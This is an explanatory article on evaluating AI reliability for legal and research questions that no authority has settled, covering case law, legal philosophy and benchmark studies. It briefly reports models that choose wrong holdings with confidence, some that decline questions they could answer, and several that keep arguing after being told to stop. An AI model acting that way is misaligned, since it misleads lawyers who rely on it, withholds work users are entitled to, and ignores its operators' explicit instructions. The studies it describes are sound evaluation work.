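# How reliable is AI on questions that no authority has settled?

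## What is a question of first impression?

A question of first impression is a legal question that no court with authority over the matter has decided. The phrase comes from legal systems built on precedent, in which judges settle most disputes by looking at how earlier courts settled similar ones. When no earlier decision governs, the judge still has to rule, but on other grounds. Researchers are in a comparable position when they work on unsolved problems, as are doctors when the trials of a treatment are inconclusive. People now put all of these kinds of questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Judging the replies is harder than judging a model's recall of settled facts, because there is no accepted answer to check them against.

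According to Nolo's *Case of First Impression*, a question counts as new if it is new within the court's own jurisdiction, so the same question can be settled in Oklahoma and open in Nebraska. Griffin (2025) argues in *The Law of First Impression* that whether an issue counts as new also depends entirely on how abstractly one describes it.

Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, used Claude to write some thirty-one documents, including reports on his possible defence, and federal agents seized them. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff wrote that the dispute appeared to raise a "question of first impression nationwide": does attorney-client privilege or a related protection cover a person's exchanges with a public AI platform about a pending criminal investigation? The question was new when put in those terms, but lawyers have long known how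 to ask whether privilege covers a conversation with someone who is not a lawyer. Rakoff rejected the privilege claim largely by applying the existing test, which requires a confidential communication between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Griffin objects that courts attach special procedural rules to first-impression issues on the assumption that they are less predictable than others, which nobody has shown to be true.

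### Binding and persuasive authority

An authority is a source that supports an answer. A court must follow binding authority and may follow persuasive authority. In *Hart v. Massanari*, the federal appeals judge Alex Kozinski (2001) explained that a US trial judge must apply a controlling decision of the Supreme Court or the regional court of appeals, however unwise the rule seems. A decision of the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, binds only courts inside that circuit. Trial court rulings bind no other court, and even the courts of appeals gave precedential force to only about a fifth of their decisions at the time. Treatises and law review articles never bind, though some are more persuasive than others, according to Scalia Law's *First Year Legal Research Guide*.

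A question can lack binding authority and still have many relevant sources. Kozinski wrote that federal judges facing a novel issue consult other courts, including lower and foreign ones, along with treatises and articles, and then follow one line of reasoning or develop their own. They are expected to acknowledge the contrary views. An answer to a first-impression question may therefore cite a dozen sources accurately and still be wrong if it presents one of them as controlling.

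Kozinski also saw a drawback in the system. The first appellate panel to publish a precedential opinion on a point sets the rule for its whole circuit, even if the lawyers argued it poorly.

### Undecided, divided, or hard to find

A circuit split occurs when federal courts of appeals for different regions give conflicting answers to the same question. A lawyer in a region whose court has ruled can cite binding authority. A lawyer in a region whose court has not ruled faces a question of first impression but, unlike with a question no court has decided, can draw on persuasive opinions on both sides. The Supreme Court can end the conflict, but it sometimes waits for more lower courts to consider the question. Its caseload has also shrunk over three decades to a historic low. In *5 Circuit Splits To Watch At The High Court*, lawyers told Law360 that the Court's waning interest in resolving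 splits was one of the main causes.

An open question can start to look like a divided one within days. Rakoff held that the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for litigation, did not cover Heppner's documents either, because Heppner had made them without direction from his lawyers. Shortly before, a federal court in Michigan had ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a plaintiff acting without a lawyer did not lose work-product protection by using AI, since AI platforms are "tools, not persons". The law firm Wilson Elser said the two courts had seemingly taken opposite paths. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* treats both rulings as ordinary applications of existing doctrine. The second reading has some merit, because Heppner had a lawyer and the Michigan plaintiff did not. Both are trial court decisions, so neither binds other courts. An accurate account in the following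 weeks would have included two relevant rulings, no controlling one, and some doubt about whether the two conflict.

Other questions have an answer that is hard to find. The decision that started the argument in *Hart v. Massanari* appeared in the printed reports as one line in a long table, and a lawyer who wanted to read it had to go to the clerk's office or a commercial database. That decision was not binding, but a binding answer in an old statute or local ordinance can be just as obscure, and failing to find it does not make the question open.

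### How a court decided one

On 27 February 2026 the Supreme Court of Nebraska decided *Green Plains Trade Group LLC v. Archer Daniels Midland Company*, a dispute between two ethanol producers. Green Plains alleged that Archer Daniels Midland (ADM) had driven down a benchmark price through large, well-timed deliveries and cheap sales at a terminal in Argo, Illinois, while holding derivatives that gained value as the price fell. Green Plains had tied its sales contracts to the benchmark, so it earned less on them.

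It sued under section 766A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law that binds a court only if the court adopts it. Nebraska already allowed a claim against someone who induces the other party to break a contract. Section 766A would add a claim against someone who prevents the plaintiff from performing or makes the plaintiff's own performance more expensive or burdensome.

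A federal trial court in Illinois, where the case began, found no Nebraska decision on the point and thought it therefore had to choose the narrower view of liability. The Seventh Circuit said the trial court should instead have predicted what Nebraska's highest court would do, or asked that court. The Seventh Circuit then asked it.

Both companies then told the Nebraska justices that two earlier decisions, *Pettit v. Paxton* (1998) and *Recio v. Evers* (2009), had already settled the question. Green Plains read them as adopting section 766A, and ADM read them as rejecting it. Justice Papik, writing for the court, reviewed the facts of those cases and disagreed with both companies. In *Pettit* the court had quoted the section and found that it did not fit the dispute. In *Recio* it had assumed that the plaintiff relied on the other theory, and added that a 766A claim would fail anyway because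 the plaintiff had not proven any loss. Neither case contained a holding (the point a court actually decides) on whether Nebraska recognises the claim.

After considering precedent, the court turned to an 1866 Nebraska statute that adopts the common law of England where it is applicable and consistent with the constitution and legislation. Green Plains would have had a strong case if English judges had recognised this kind of claim, but neither side had said much about whether they had, so the justices ordered more briefs. Green Plains responded with analogies, including a 1707 judgment against a landowner who fired guns to scare waterfowl away from a neighbour's decoys and an 1853 judgment against an opera house that lured away a rival's singer. The court thought neither was close enough, because the gunshots interfered with the use of land and the singer had broken her contract. A clause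 in the state constitution guaranteeing a remedy for every injury did not help either, because judges had already interpreted it as creating no new rights.

Elsewhere, courts in Oklahoma and Delaware had accepted the theory. Wyoming's had rejected it as too speculative and open to abuse, and a federal appeals court had predicted that Pennsylvania would also reject it. Papik weighed their reasons rather than counting the courts on each side. Allowing the claim would compensate losses and deter interference, but it might also duplicate existing remedies and discourage useful competition, and ADM's alleged conduct had given buyers cheaper ethanol.

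The court found reasonable arguments on each side and declined to create a new ground for suing. The deciding factor was a default rule about the court's own role: judges should not create such a ground without highly compelling reasons, and the legislature should choose when the policy arguments balance. A court with a broader view of its role could have said yes on much the same material.

In *Heppner*, Rakoff gave more weight to the purpose of work-product protection than to a 2021 ruling from his own district, which had extended the protection to material that no lawyer had directed. He was free to disagree with that ruling and did, on the ground that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. *How To Handle First-Impression Issues* (Rotter, 2025) gives advocates similar advice. It tells them to admit that no precedent is on point and then to argue from the statute's text, the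 legislature's intent, analogous rulings and the reasoning of other jurisdictions. A good answer from a model would generally contain the same admission and kinds of argument.

### Open problems outside the law

In 1990 nobody had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, although mathematicians had been trying for about 350 years. It was true all the same, as Andrew Wiles showed in a proof published in 1995. Most unsolved research problems likewise have an answer that nobody has found yet, which makes them attractive as tests for AI. One exception is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, and mathematicians still disagree about whether there is any further fact to find.

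In medicine, there are more often plenty of sources, but they don't settle the question. Suppose the combined trials of a drug are compatible with anything from a 25% fall in deaths to a 10% rise. The drug might then help, have no effect or do slight harm. It has "no proven benefit", which is easy to misreport in a summary as "proven to have no benefit". Plausible reasoning is a poor substitute for the missing result. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. In 1989, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

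A court's ruling changes the law it describes, but no journal or guideline committee can change a drug's effect or whether a theorem is true. In science, medicine and mathematics, "authority" can therefore only mean strong evidence, such as a checked proof, a replicated experiment, or a large and well-run trial. Part of a medical question may still have no factual answer, because whether a small chance of benefit is worth a known side effect depends on what the patient values.

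### Is there a right answer to find?

Legal philosophers disagree about whether a question of first impression has a right answer. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford philosopher, thought that legal rules sometimes don't settle a case. He held that a legal system rests on a "rule of recognition", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains as a test for identifying the group's valid rules. But the rules that pass this test are written in general words, which Hart said have an "open texture", meaning that they are clear in familiar cases but uncertain in borderline ones.

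In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gives the example of a rule that bars vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor-car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy motor-car with an electric motor. Hart attributed this uncertainty to the limits of foresight as well as language. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and until the case of the toy car arises, they have not decided how much quiet they would give up for children's pleasure. Whoever applies the rule must ask whether the new case resembles the plain one in relevant respects, and the conclusion, though it need not be arbitrary, is "in effect a choice". For a very general standard, such as a duty to charge a "fair rate", Hart denied that the difficult cases have a uniquely correct answer.

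Hart saw discretion as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding, somewhere between arbitrary choice and applying a fixed rule. *H.L.A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013) gives this as the thesis of *Discretion* (2013), an essay he wrote at Harvard in 1956 but never published himself.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, doubted that wording alone settles even the plain cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but we cannot tell whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for.

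Ronald Dworkin argued against Hart in "The Model of Rules" (1967) and "Hard Cases" (1975) that law contains principles as well as rules, and that principles still bind judges when no rule settles a case. He pointed to *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a New York court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim. The statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property, but the judges relied on the principle that no one should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin accepted that judges need judgement and that some have the last word. He denied that they have discretion in a strong sense, in which no standard set by the relevant authority binds them on the point. He imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who would find the answer that best fits and justifies the whole body of law. Real judges may disagree about that answer and cannot prove it, but they are still trying to find it. The philosopher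 Roger Shiner thinks Hart partly invited this attack through the language and images he used to describe how judges make rules.

The two views differ on what makes an answer wrong. A model might have argued in January 2026 for recognising section 766A in Nebraska, while making clear that the state's courts had not decided. For Hart, that answer could fail by misreading *Pettit*, ignoring relevant considerations or falling outside the range of reasonable compromises. If it avoided these errors, the February ruling does not show that it was mistaken, although repeating it in March as a statement of Nebraska law would be a mistake. For Dworkin, either yes or no was already the wrong answer in January, and the court may have chosen the wrong one. Under both views, a later ruling does not establish whether an earlier answer was right on the merits.

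Answers to two related questions can be marked right or wrong whichever philosopher's view one accepts. In January, the correct answer to "Has Nebraska decided this?" was no. Any answer to "Will its Supreme Court recognise the claim?" was a forecast, which could be checked against the court's later decision.

### How a model answers, and what can be missing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. Software then selects a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the model's parameters, the numbers used in this computation, by training it to predict a huge body of text. They then train it further on examples and feedback to make its responses more useful. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before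 the final answer. None of this requires looking anything up. The same computation produces the names of both real and invented cases, which is why models can fabricate citations.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a database or the web and adds passages from the documents it finds to the model's input. A model working as an agent can search repeatedly. This gives the user sources to check, but the search may still miss the governing case, or it may return *Pettit*, where a long quotation of section 766A could be mistaken for an endorsement.

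A model can lack a source for three reasons, and each calls for a different reply. In the Nebraska example, suppose a user in March 2026 uploads only *Pettit* and *Recio*. The decisive ruling is not in the text shown to the model, so the model should say that these two documents do not settle the question. If the user uploads nothing and the model's training data ended in 2025, the model does not know about the ruling and should state the limits of its information or run a search. The reply that no Nebraska court has decided the question was correct only before the ruling was issued, as in January 2026.

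Experiments can easily confuse a missing passage with an unsettled question. If researchers delete the relevant passage from a document and check whether a model notices, they test how well it reads that document but learn little about whether it can tell that no court has ever ruled. People also find it hard to establish that no court has ruled, because the claim rests on a search that found nothing. Rakoff wrote only that the *Heppner* ruling "appears" to answer a new question, and added in a footnote that the court knew of no earlier case and the parties had not identified one.

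## How can reliability be measured without an answer key?

Researchers usually test a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and report the share it gets right. They could not have done that with the Nebraska question in January 2026, because the court had not yet ruled. Without a known answer, they can still measure whether the model declines when it should, whether it gives the same reply twice, whether its confidence is justified and whether its reasoning is sound. An unreliable model can still do well on any one of these measures.

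### Removing the right answer

One method is to remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question and see whether the model picks a wrong one. Demir (2026) did this in *Commit or Abstain?* with CaseHOLD, a set of questions in which a model has to identify the holding for which a court cited an earlier case. In about a third of the questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. Demir also added an option to every question saying that none of the listed holdings was right.

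A model can then make two kinds of error. The wrong-pick rate is how often the model picks an option when none is correct. This rate ranged from 38% to 86% for the six text-generating models Demir tested. The false-abstention rate is how often the model declines to choose when one of the options is correct. Neither rate means much alone, since a model that always abstains has a wrong-pick rate of zero.

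To combine them, Demir scores a system by its cost:

cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

An unnecessary review occurs when a system passes a question to a person even though the correct holding was among the options. Let k be the number of unnecessary reviews that are as bad as one wrong citation. Suppose two invented systems, Bold and Cautious, are each given 100 questions, 40 of which have no correct option. For simplicity, suppose also that whenever either system picks an option on the other 60, it picks the right one.

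| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong picks, out of 40 | 20 (50%) | 8 (20%) |
| False abstentions, out of 60 | 3 (5%) | 24 (40%) |
| Accuracy | 77% | 68% |
| Cost when k = 1 | 23 | 32 |
| Cost when k = 10 | 203 | 104 |

Bold has higher ordinary accuracy, and it is the better system if a false citation is only as bad as a wasted trip to the database. The ranking flips when a false citation is k = 1.75 times as bad, so a lawyer who thinks it is twice as bad should prefer Cautious, which is far better at k = 10. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool should decide how much risk to accept, rather than its vendor.

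Some systems return a probability for each option, which lets the user decide how cautious to be. Suppose a system gives probability p that its pick is right and 1 − p that no listed holding is right. If sending a right pick for review counts as a loss of 1 and citing a wrong one counts as a loss of k, the average loss is k × (1 − p) for citing the pick and p for sending it for review. Citing is better only if p is above k / (k + 1), which is 50% when k = 1 and about 91% when k = 10.

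How well the rule works depends on how accurate the probabilities are. In a pilot on 1,000 questions, Demir asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to state its confidence with each answer. Its stated confidence averaged 91% on the answers it got wrong. Rejecting every answer with a stated confidence below 90% considerably reduced the number of wrong answers, but finding a suitable cut-off requires questions whose answers are already known.

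The format also helps the model by listing the possibility that no court has decided the point as a choice. People who ask a chatbot about an unsettled point rarely mention that possibility.

### Asking the same question again

Stability is the share of times a model gives its most common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. In an example from *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), a model is given the same dispute 20 times and favors one party 14 times and the other six, so its stability is 70%. With only two possible answers, stability cannot fall below 50%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured stability on 500 questions drawn from cases that had divided appeal judges.

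Stability can be measured without an answer key, which makes it attractive for open questions. It differs from confidence, which is a model's certainty about a single answer. In the example, all 20 replies could state 90% confidence, including the six that contradicted the others. Most users ask only once, so they would never see the contradiction.

Twenty runs can also fail to show that a model's answers vary. If a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time, all 20 runs will return the same answer about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and a researcher would then record the model as perfectly stable.

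More importantly, a model can easily be stable for bad reasons. A program that always favoured whichever party the question named first would score 100% for stability. If the arguments really are balanced, 20 identical verdicts for one side might mislead people more than a 14–6 split, which at least shows anyone who repeats the question that it is close. A model that replied 20 times that no court had ruled, and set out the same arguments for each side, would be stable in a useful way, but it would get the same score as the program.

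### Waiting for the outcome

Some open questions are eventually settled, and researchers can then check what a model predicted. They usually measure calibration this way. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. If a well-calibrated model gives 50 claims a 70% chance each, about 35 turn out to be true.

The expected calibration error is a common measure of how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the claims into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of claims that proved right. They then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its band. Suppose a model makes 50 claims at 70% confidence, of which 30 are right, and 50 at 90%, of which 45 are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the error is 5 points.

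The Brier score measures the accuracy of the probabilities themselves. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to yes, and o is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it turns out to be no. Forecasters average this over many questions, and lower is better. A model that in January gave a 30% chance that Nebraska would recognise the section 766A claim would have scored 0.09 when the court declined in February. One that gave 80% would have scored 0.64. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25.

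A forecaster can be well calibrated and still tell us very little. If seven of ten questions resolve as yes, someone who says 70% for all ten is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who says 90% for those seven and 10% for the other three is slightly underconfident, but has a better score of 0.01 and is much more useful.

Brier scores don't adjust for difficulty, so a forecaster can improve them by sticking to easy questions. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem in its contests between people and AI by comparing both sides on the same questions. To calculate the head-to-head score, it divides the probability the AI team gave to what happened by the probability the human team gave, takes the natural logarithm of the result, and multiplies by 100. If the AI team gave 60% and the human team 75%, the AI team scores about −22.

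The bots in the spring 2026 contest were programs that typically searched for news and then had one or more language models produce a forecast. Questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A team of the ten best bots competed against a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus had chosen for their records. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

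The bots trailed the professionals by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 in the latest round, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That gap is roughly the difference between giving a 74.8% and a 75% chance to something that then happens. The best people still have a small edge as individuals, with four of the ten professionals ranking above every bot. Choosing the bots carefully also matters a lot, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

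A second contest, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company argues that an AI relying on market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It also says models have not matched its forecasters in client work, though the sample is small. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an obvious interest in the matter, but its complaint that contest questions are short-term is fair. The complaint also applies to Metaculus, whose spring questions all resolved between January and May.

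Current AI systems can weigh incomplete evidence about the near future roughly as well as very good human forecasters. That skill is relevant to predicting how a court will rule, but appeals often take years, and most questions in forecasting contests concern events rather than arguments. A forecast of a ruling can also be excellent while the legal view behind it is poor, because the task is to predict what judges will do.

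### Comparing a model with divided judges

If no outcome will settle a question, researchers can compare a model's confidence with how qualified people divided on it. If a model assigns 99% probability to one side of a point on which judges split four to three, its analysis probably leaves something out.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, turned this into a measurement using the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments record how many judges voted each way. They distinguished confidence calibration, in which a model should be unsure when it is likely to be wrong, from human calibration, in which it should be unsure when people are. For human calibration they used a distance called DistCE:

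DistCE = ½ × (|q₁ − p₁| + |q₂ − p₂|)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the shares of judges voting for and against finding a violation, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the same outcomes. Suppose seven judges vote 5–2 for a violation, or 71% to 29%. A model that gives a violation a 95% probability is 0.24 away from the judges' split, and one that gives it 70% is 0.01 away.

The models in the study were classifiers built on LegalBERT, a small language model adapted to legal text, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. Their average distance from the judges was 0.25 when the judges were unanimous and 0.41 when they split. Xu and colleagues then applied a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme. It cut the expected calibration error from 24 points to 3. The average distance fell to 0.28 when the judges split but rose to 0.37 when they were unanimous,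 because the correction lowered the model's confidence across the board without improving its ability to distinguish contentious cases from clear ones. Training on the actual vote shares barely changed the result for split cases.

Votes are an imperfect guide to whether a question is open. The judges divided on only about 7% of the 17,604 allegations in the data, and about 60% of the divided seven-judge votes had a single dissenter. Each year the Court labels some judgments "key cases", which often involve new legal issues. The researchers expected more disagreement in these and found slightly less. Legal experts suggested that the Court chooses key cases after they are decided and prefers those on which its judges agreed. A panel can also be unanimous on a question that no court has faced before.

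More recently, in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three people with legal training answer 14 questions about each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions, such as whether the opinion followed a law's text or its purpose. Ten current large language models answered the same questions, and both people and models could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model chose that option more often when the three people split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when they gave three different answers.

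This looks better than the LegalBERT result, in which how difficult a split case was for the model was almost unrelated to how deeply the judges had split. But the three people had only three possible answers, so whenever they all differed, one must have chosen "hard to say". The models may partly have been agreeing with that person. The questions were also about how to read an existing opinion, which is easier to settle than what the law should be.

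Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, chose numerical questions with no correct answer. The law often requires people to act "reasonably", so they asked for the reasonable number of weeks to return a product bought online, or the reasonable length of a police traffic stop in minutes. They put 25 such questions to 26 models, 20 times each, and surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave reasonable amounts and the rest ideal ones. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of human answers but varied much less. To illustrate with invented numbers, people might say anything from two to eight weeks, with an average of four, while a model outputs four nearly every time, which is a sensible answer but makes a loose standard look like a fixed rule.

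The models were told to give only a number and no reasoning, which may have added to this effect. A model that would normally have replied "somewhere between two and eight weeks, depending on the product" could not do so. How well a model matches people also depends on which people it is compared with. Patel and colleagues found that the models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents, and more favourable to companies and the government than people's answers generally were. They describe these findings as preliminary.

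### Grading the reasoning

Experts can also grade an answer's argument separately from its conclusion. For example, a lawyer might mark two invented answers to the Nebraska question from 0 to 3 on four points: whether each correctly says if the state's courts have decided the question, reads the earlier cases accurately, weighs other states' rulings, and considers whether judges or legislators should create the claim. The first answer says that the question is open, handles *Pettit* and *Recio* properly, and concludes that the court should recognise the claim. It gets 11 out of 12. The second says that *Pettit* already rejected the claim, and gets 2. The court later reached the second answer's conclusion, but the first would still have been more useful to a lawyer in January.

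In *LP-Eval*, Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) developed a grading scheme of this type with law professors. The task is narrower: a model reads a paragraph from a decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union and states the legal rule it contains. Graders first check that the statement has the necessary parts, for example that it expresses a rule and doesn't merely report a fact. They then mark qualities such as faithfulness to the source, conciseness and independence from the facts of the case, and give an overall mark from 1 to 3.

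A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law applied the scheme to 100 statements by two openly available models and found 95 valid. The average overall mark was 2.66 for statements drawn from well-established decisions and 2.35 for those drawn from recent ones. The court had decided the recent cases too, and the models were given the relevant text, so the gap does not show a weakness on unsettled law. Marks for faithfulness were almost the same in both groups (2.97 and 2.94). The recent statements lost marks mainly because they were wordier and relied more on references to their sources. LP-Eval therefore has no results on questions that a court has left open, although its practice of marking each quality separately would suit them.

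Expert time is expensive, so researchers often have another model do the grading. Xu, Lindholm and colleagues tried three models as graders, and two of them gave every statement top marks. The third, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, agreed fairly closely with the experts, especially when it worked through the grading scheme step by step instead of giving only an overall mark. However, it did not detect the difference the experts had seen between established and recent cases.

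Some evidence suggests that model graders do worst on unsettled questions. In *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, model and human marks differed most on answers where the human graders disagreed more among themselves. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several models with a legal expert in judging whether selected passages justified the outcome of human rights cases. The models often contradicted one another on the same document, while the expert's judgements were steady. The test used only 30 documents, too few to put much weight on the exact agreement figures. A program can check proposed solutions to some open problems in mathematics and computing, but no such program exists for arguments about tort law.

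### Hidden answers and missing ones

Most of these tests use questions that somebody has already answered. In Demir's experiment, the correct holding is still in the original court opinion, and the model only has to notice that none of the five options fits the passage. Demir lists this "constructed absence" as a limitation and notes that authority can also be missing because a later court overruled the case, or because the case comes from the wrong jurisdiction or does not exist.

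A low wrong-pick rate is still a good sign, because a model that picks the most similar holding on a quiz will probably do the same in a memo. But like the deleted-passage tests, a low rate is weak evidence that the model can tell when no court has ruled.

A model may also remember the answer that researchers think they have hidden. Zheng and colleagues gave ten models the facts and the main legal question from 110 Supreme Court cases that had divided the justices, with no information about any judge. The models' answers matched the Court's 91% of the time on average, while always giving the more common answer would have matched only 57% of the time. The researchers attribute this mostly to recall. Studies that use decided cases to see how models handle difficult questions may therefore be testing the models' memory. Changing the names and details helps, but a model can still recognise a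 famous dispute.

A stricter test would use questions that are still open. Federal courts sometimes formally ask a state's highest court to settle a point of state law, as the Seventh Circuit did in the ethanol case. Researchers could put each of these questions to several models before the state court rules. They could immediately check whether each model describes the point as undecided, have lawyers grade its arguments without knowing the result, and compute a Brier score for its prediction after the ruling. Collecting a decent sample would take years, and the models would probably be obsolete by then. The sample would also leave out every question that never reaches a court.

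## Do models recognise that authority is missing?

Models often do not recognise that the right authority is missing. Many current models pick the closest one available instead, while some of the newest make the opposite mistake and decline questions they could have answered. Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers removed the answer from the prompt. Models do better in the few tests that use questions nobody has answered, but such questions tend to be easy to spot.

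### Picking the nearest holding

Demir ran all 5,314 CaseHOLD test questions, each built on a passage from a court opinion, first as published and then with the changes described earlier. In 1,670 of the changed questions, a similar holding replaced the right one, so "none" was the correct answer.

In one of these passages, the judges say it is not their place to introduce a remedy that looks better for the appellant in hindsight, and they cite a Ninth Circuit decision, *In re Bernal*. Every holding on the altered list mentions a remedy, but the holding they cited *Bernal* for is not among them. All six text-generating models picked the substitute, which is about claims and remedies that a party raised too late.

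The table gives the results for these six and for four decision models, which return probabilities instead of text.

| Model | Type | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
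| GPT-4o mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |

Gaps in the models' legal knowledge explain only part of this. Claude Haiku 5.5 found the right holding for 75% of the original questions, but when the right holding was not listed, it picked a wrong one 81% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88% on the original questions. When Demir showed it only the citation, without the passage, for a sample of 406 questions, it still chose the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that can identify so many holdings from the citation alone might be expected to detect more often that the right one is missing.

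The figures may overstate the problem for the best models. Demir chose mostly small, cheap models, ran them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, and let them output only the letter of an option. A larger model that could compare each holding with the passage at more length before answering might do better, and the same models might also do better with a different prompt.

### Decision models as a second opinion

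Developers build decision models from language models, but decision models output only a probability for each option. The company TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026 and trained it to give probabilities that match how often its answers are right. Most generative models learn partly from human raters' preferences. Demir thinks this difference in training explains why Jev is more cautious, since developers tend to reward generative models for answering.

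A user who lowers the cut-off for the probability of "none" catches more missing holdings but also rejects more right ones. When a question with a right holding was paired at random with one without, the question without a right holding got the higher probability of "none" between 73% and 89% of the time, depending on the decision model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Decision models are not clearly better at noticing that something is missing. When Demir set the cut-off for pplx-decider so that it wrongly abstained as often as Gemini, it noticed 58% of the missing holdings and Gemini noticed 62%. Its main advantage was its price, about one fifty-fifth of Gemini's. Jev had the lowest wrong-pick rate in the table, but it also rejected one in four right holdings. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a comparison of 23 models on 15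 medical datasets. When the correct option was removed from questions such as which of several conditions a patient has, even models with strong accuracy had limited ability to recognise that it was gone.

Decision models were more useful in combination with a generative model. Demir's agreement gate accepts an answer only if both models choose the same option, and sends everything else to a person. Gemini alone cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of questions. Adding pplx-decider as a check cut this to 9.4% and raised the cost by about 1%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person reviewed a question whose right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. By Demir's formula, the gate is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, as it surely is in anything a lawyer files in court.

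The same check made a weak model safer than a strong one used alone. GLM 5.3 Flash gated by pplx-decider cited a wrong holding on 12.8% of questions, well below Gemini's rate alone, at about a ninth of the cost. But the check missed half of Gemini's wrong citations, because both models had picked the same wrong holding. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as a human review, the best policy for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but sent more than half of all questions to a person.

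Many firms cannot send client documents to an outside service, so Demir also tried to teach the task to Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on one workstation. Before training, its wrong-pick rate was 22%, lower than that of any model in the table, because it answered "none" to most questions, including 58% of those with a right holding. After training on Jev's probabilities, it behaved almost exactly like Jev, with a wrong-pick rate of 31% and a false-abstention rate of 25%. After training on the correct answers instead, its wrong-pick rate was 38% and its false-abstention rate 7%, close to Gemini's.

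### Arguing from cases with nothing in common

A multiple-choice question with a "none" option shows the model that "none" is a possible answer. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether a model asked to write an argument recognises when it has no material for one.

They used disputes about trade secrets, which researchers in AI and law have long described with a standard list of 26 "factors". These are typical facts that favour one side. It helps the plaintiff if the defendant agreed not to disclose the secret, for instance, and it helps the defendant if anyone could have worked the secret out by taking the product apart. Each model received a current case and two precedents, all written as lists of factors, and had to produce a three-ply argument:

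1. The plaintiff cites a precedent that a plaintiff won and points to the factors it shares with the current case.
2. The defendant explains how that precedent differs, and cites one that a defendant won.
3. The plaintiff explains how the defendant's precedent differs.

Zhang and colleagues ran three tests, each with 30 computer-generated sets of cases. In the first, the current case shared factors with both precedents. In the second, it again shared factors with both, but the precedents came in the opposite order, so the model had to check who had won each before citing it. In the third, the current case shared no factor with either precedent. For example, the current case might involve security measures and invasive spying, while one precedent involved disclosure in negotiations and the other involved information available elsewhere. For such cases, the prompt told the model, under the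 word "IMPORTANT", to say that there was no common factor and stop.

The eight models did fairly well on the first two tests. They rarely attributed a factor to a case that lacked it, scoring above 90% on the researchers' measure of accuracy, but they left out many relevant factors. On the third test, most of them kept arguing.

| Model | Stopped as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | 57% |
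| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 23% |
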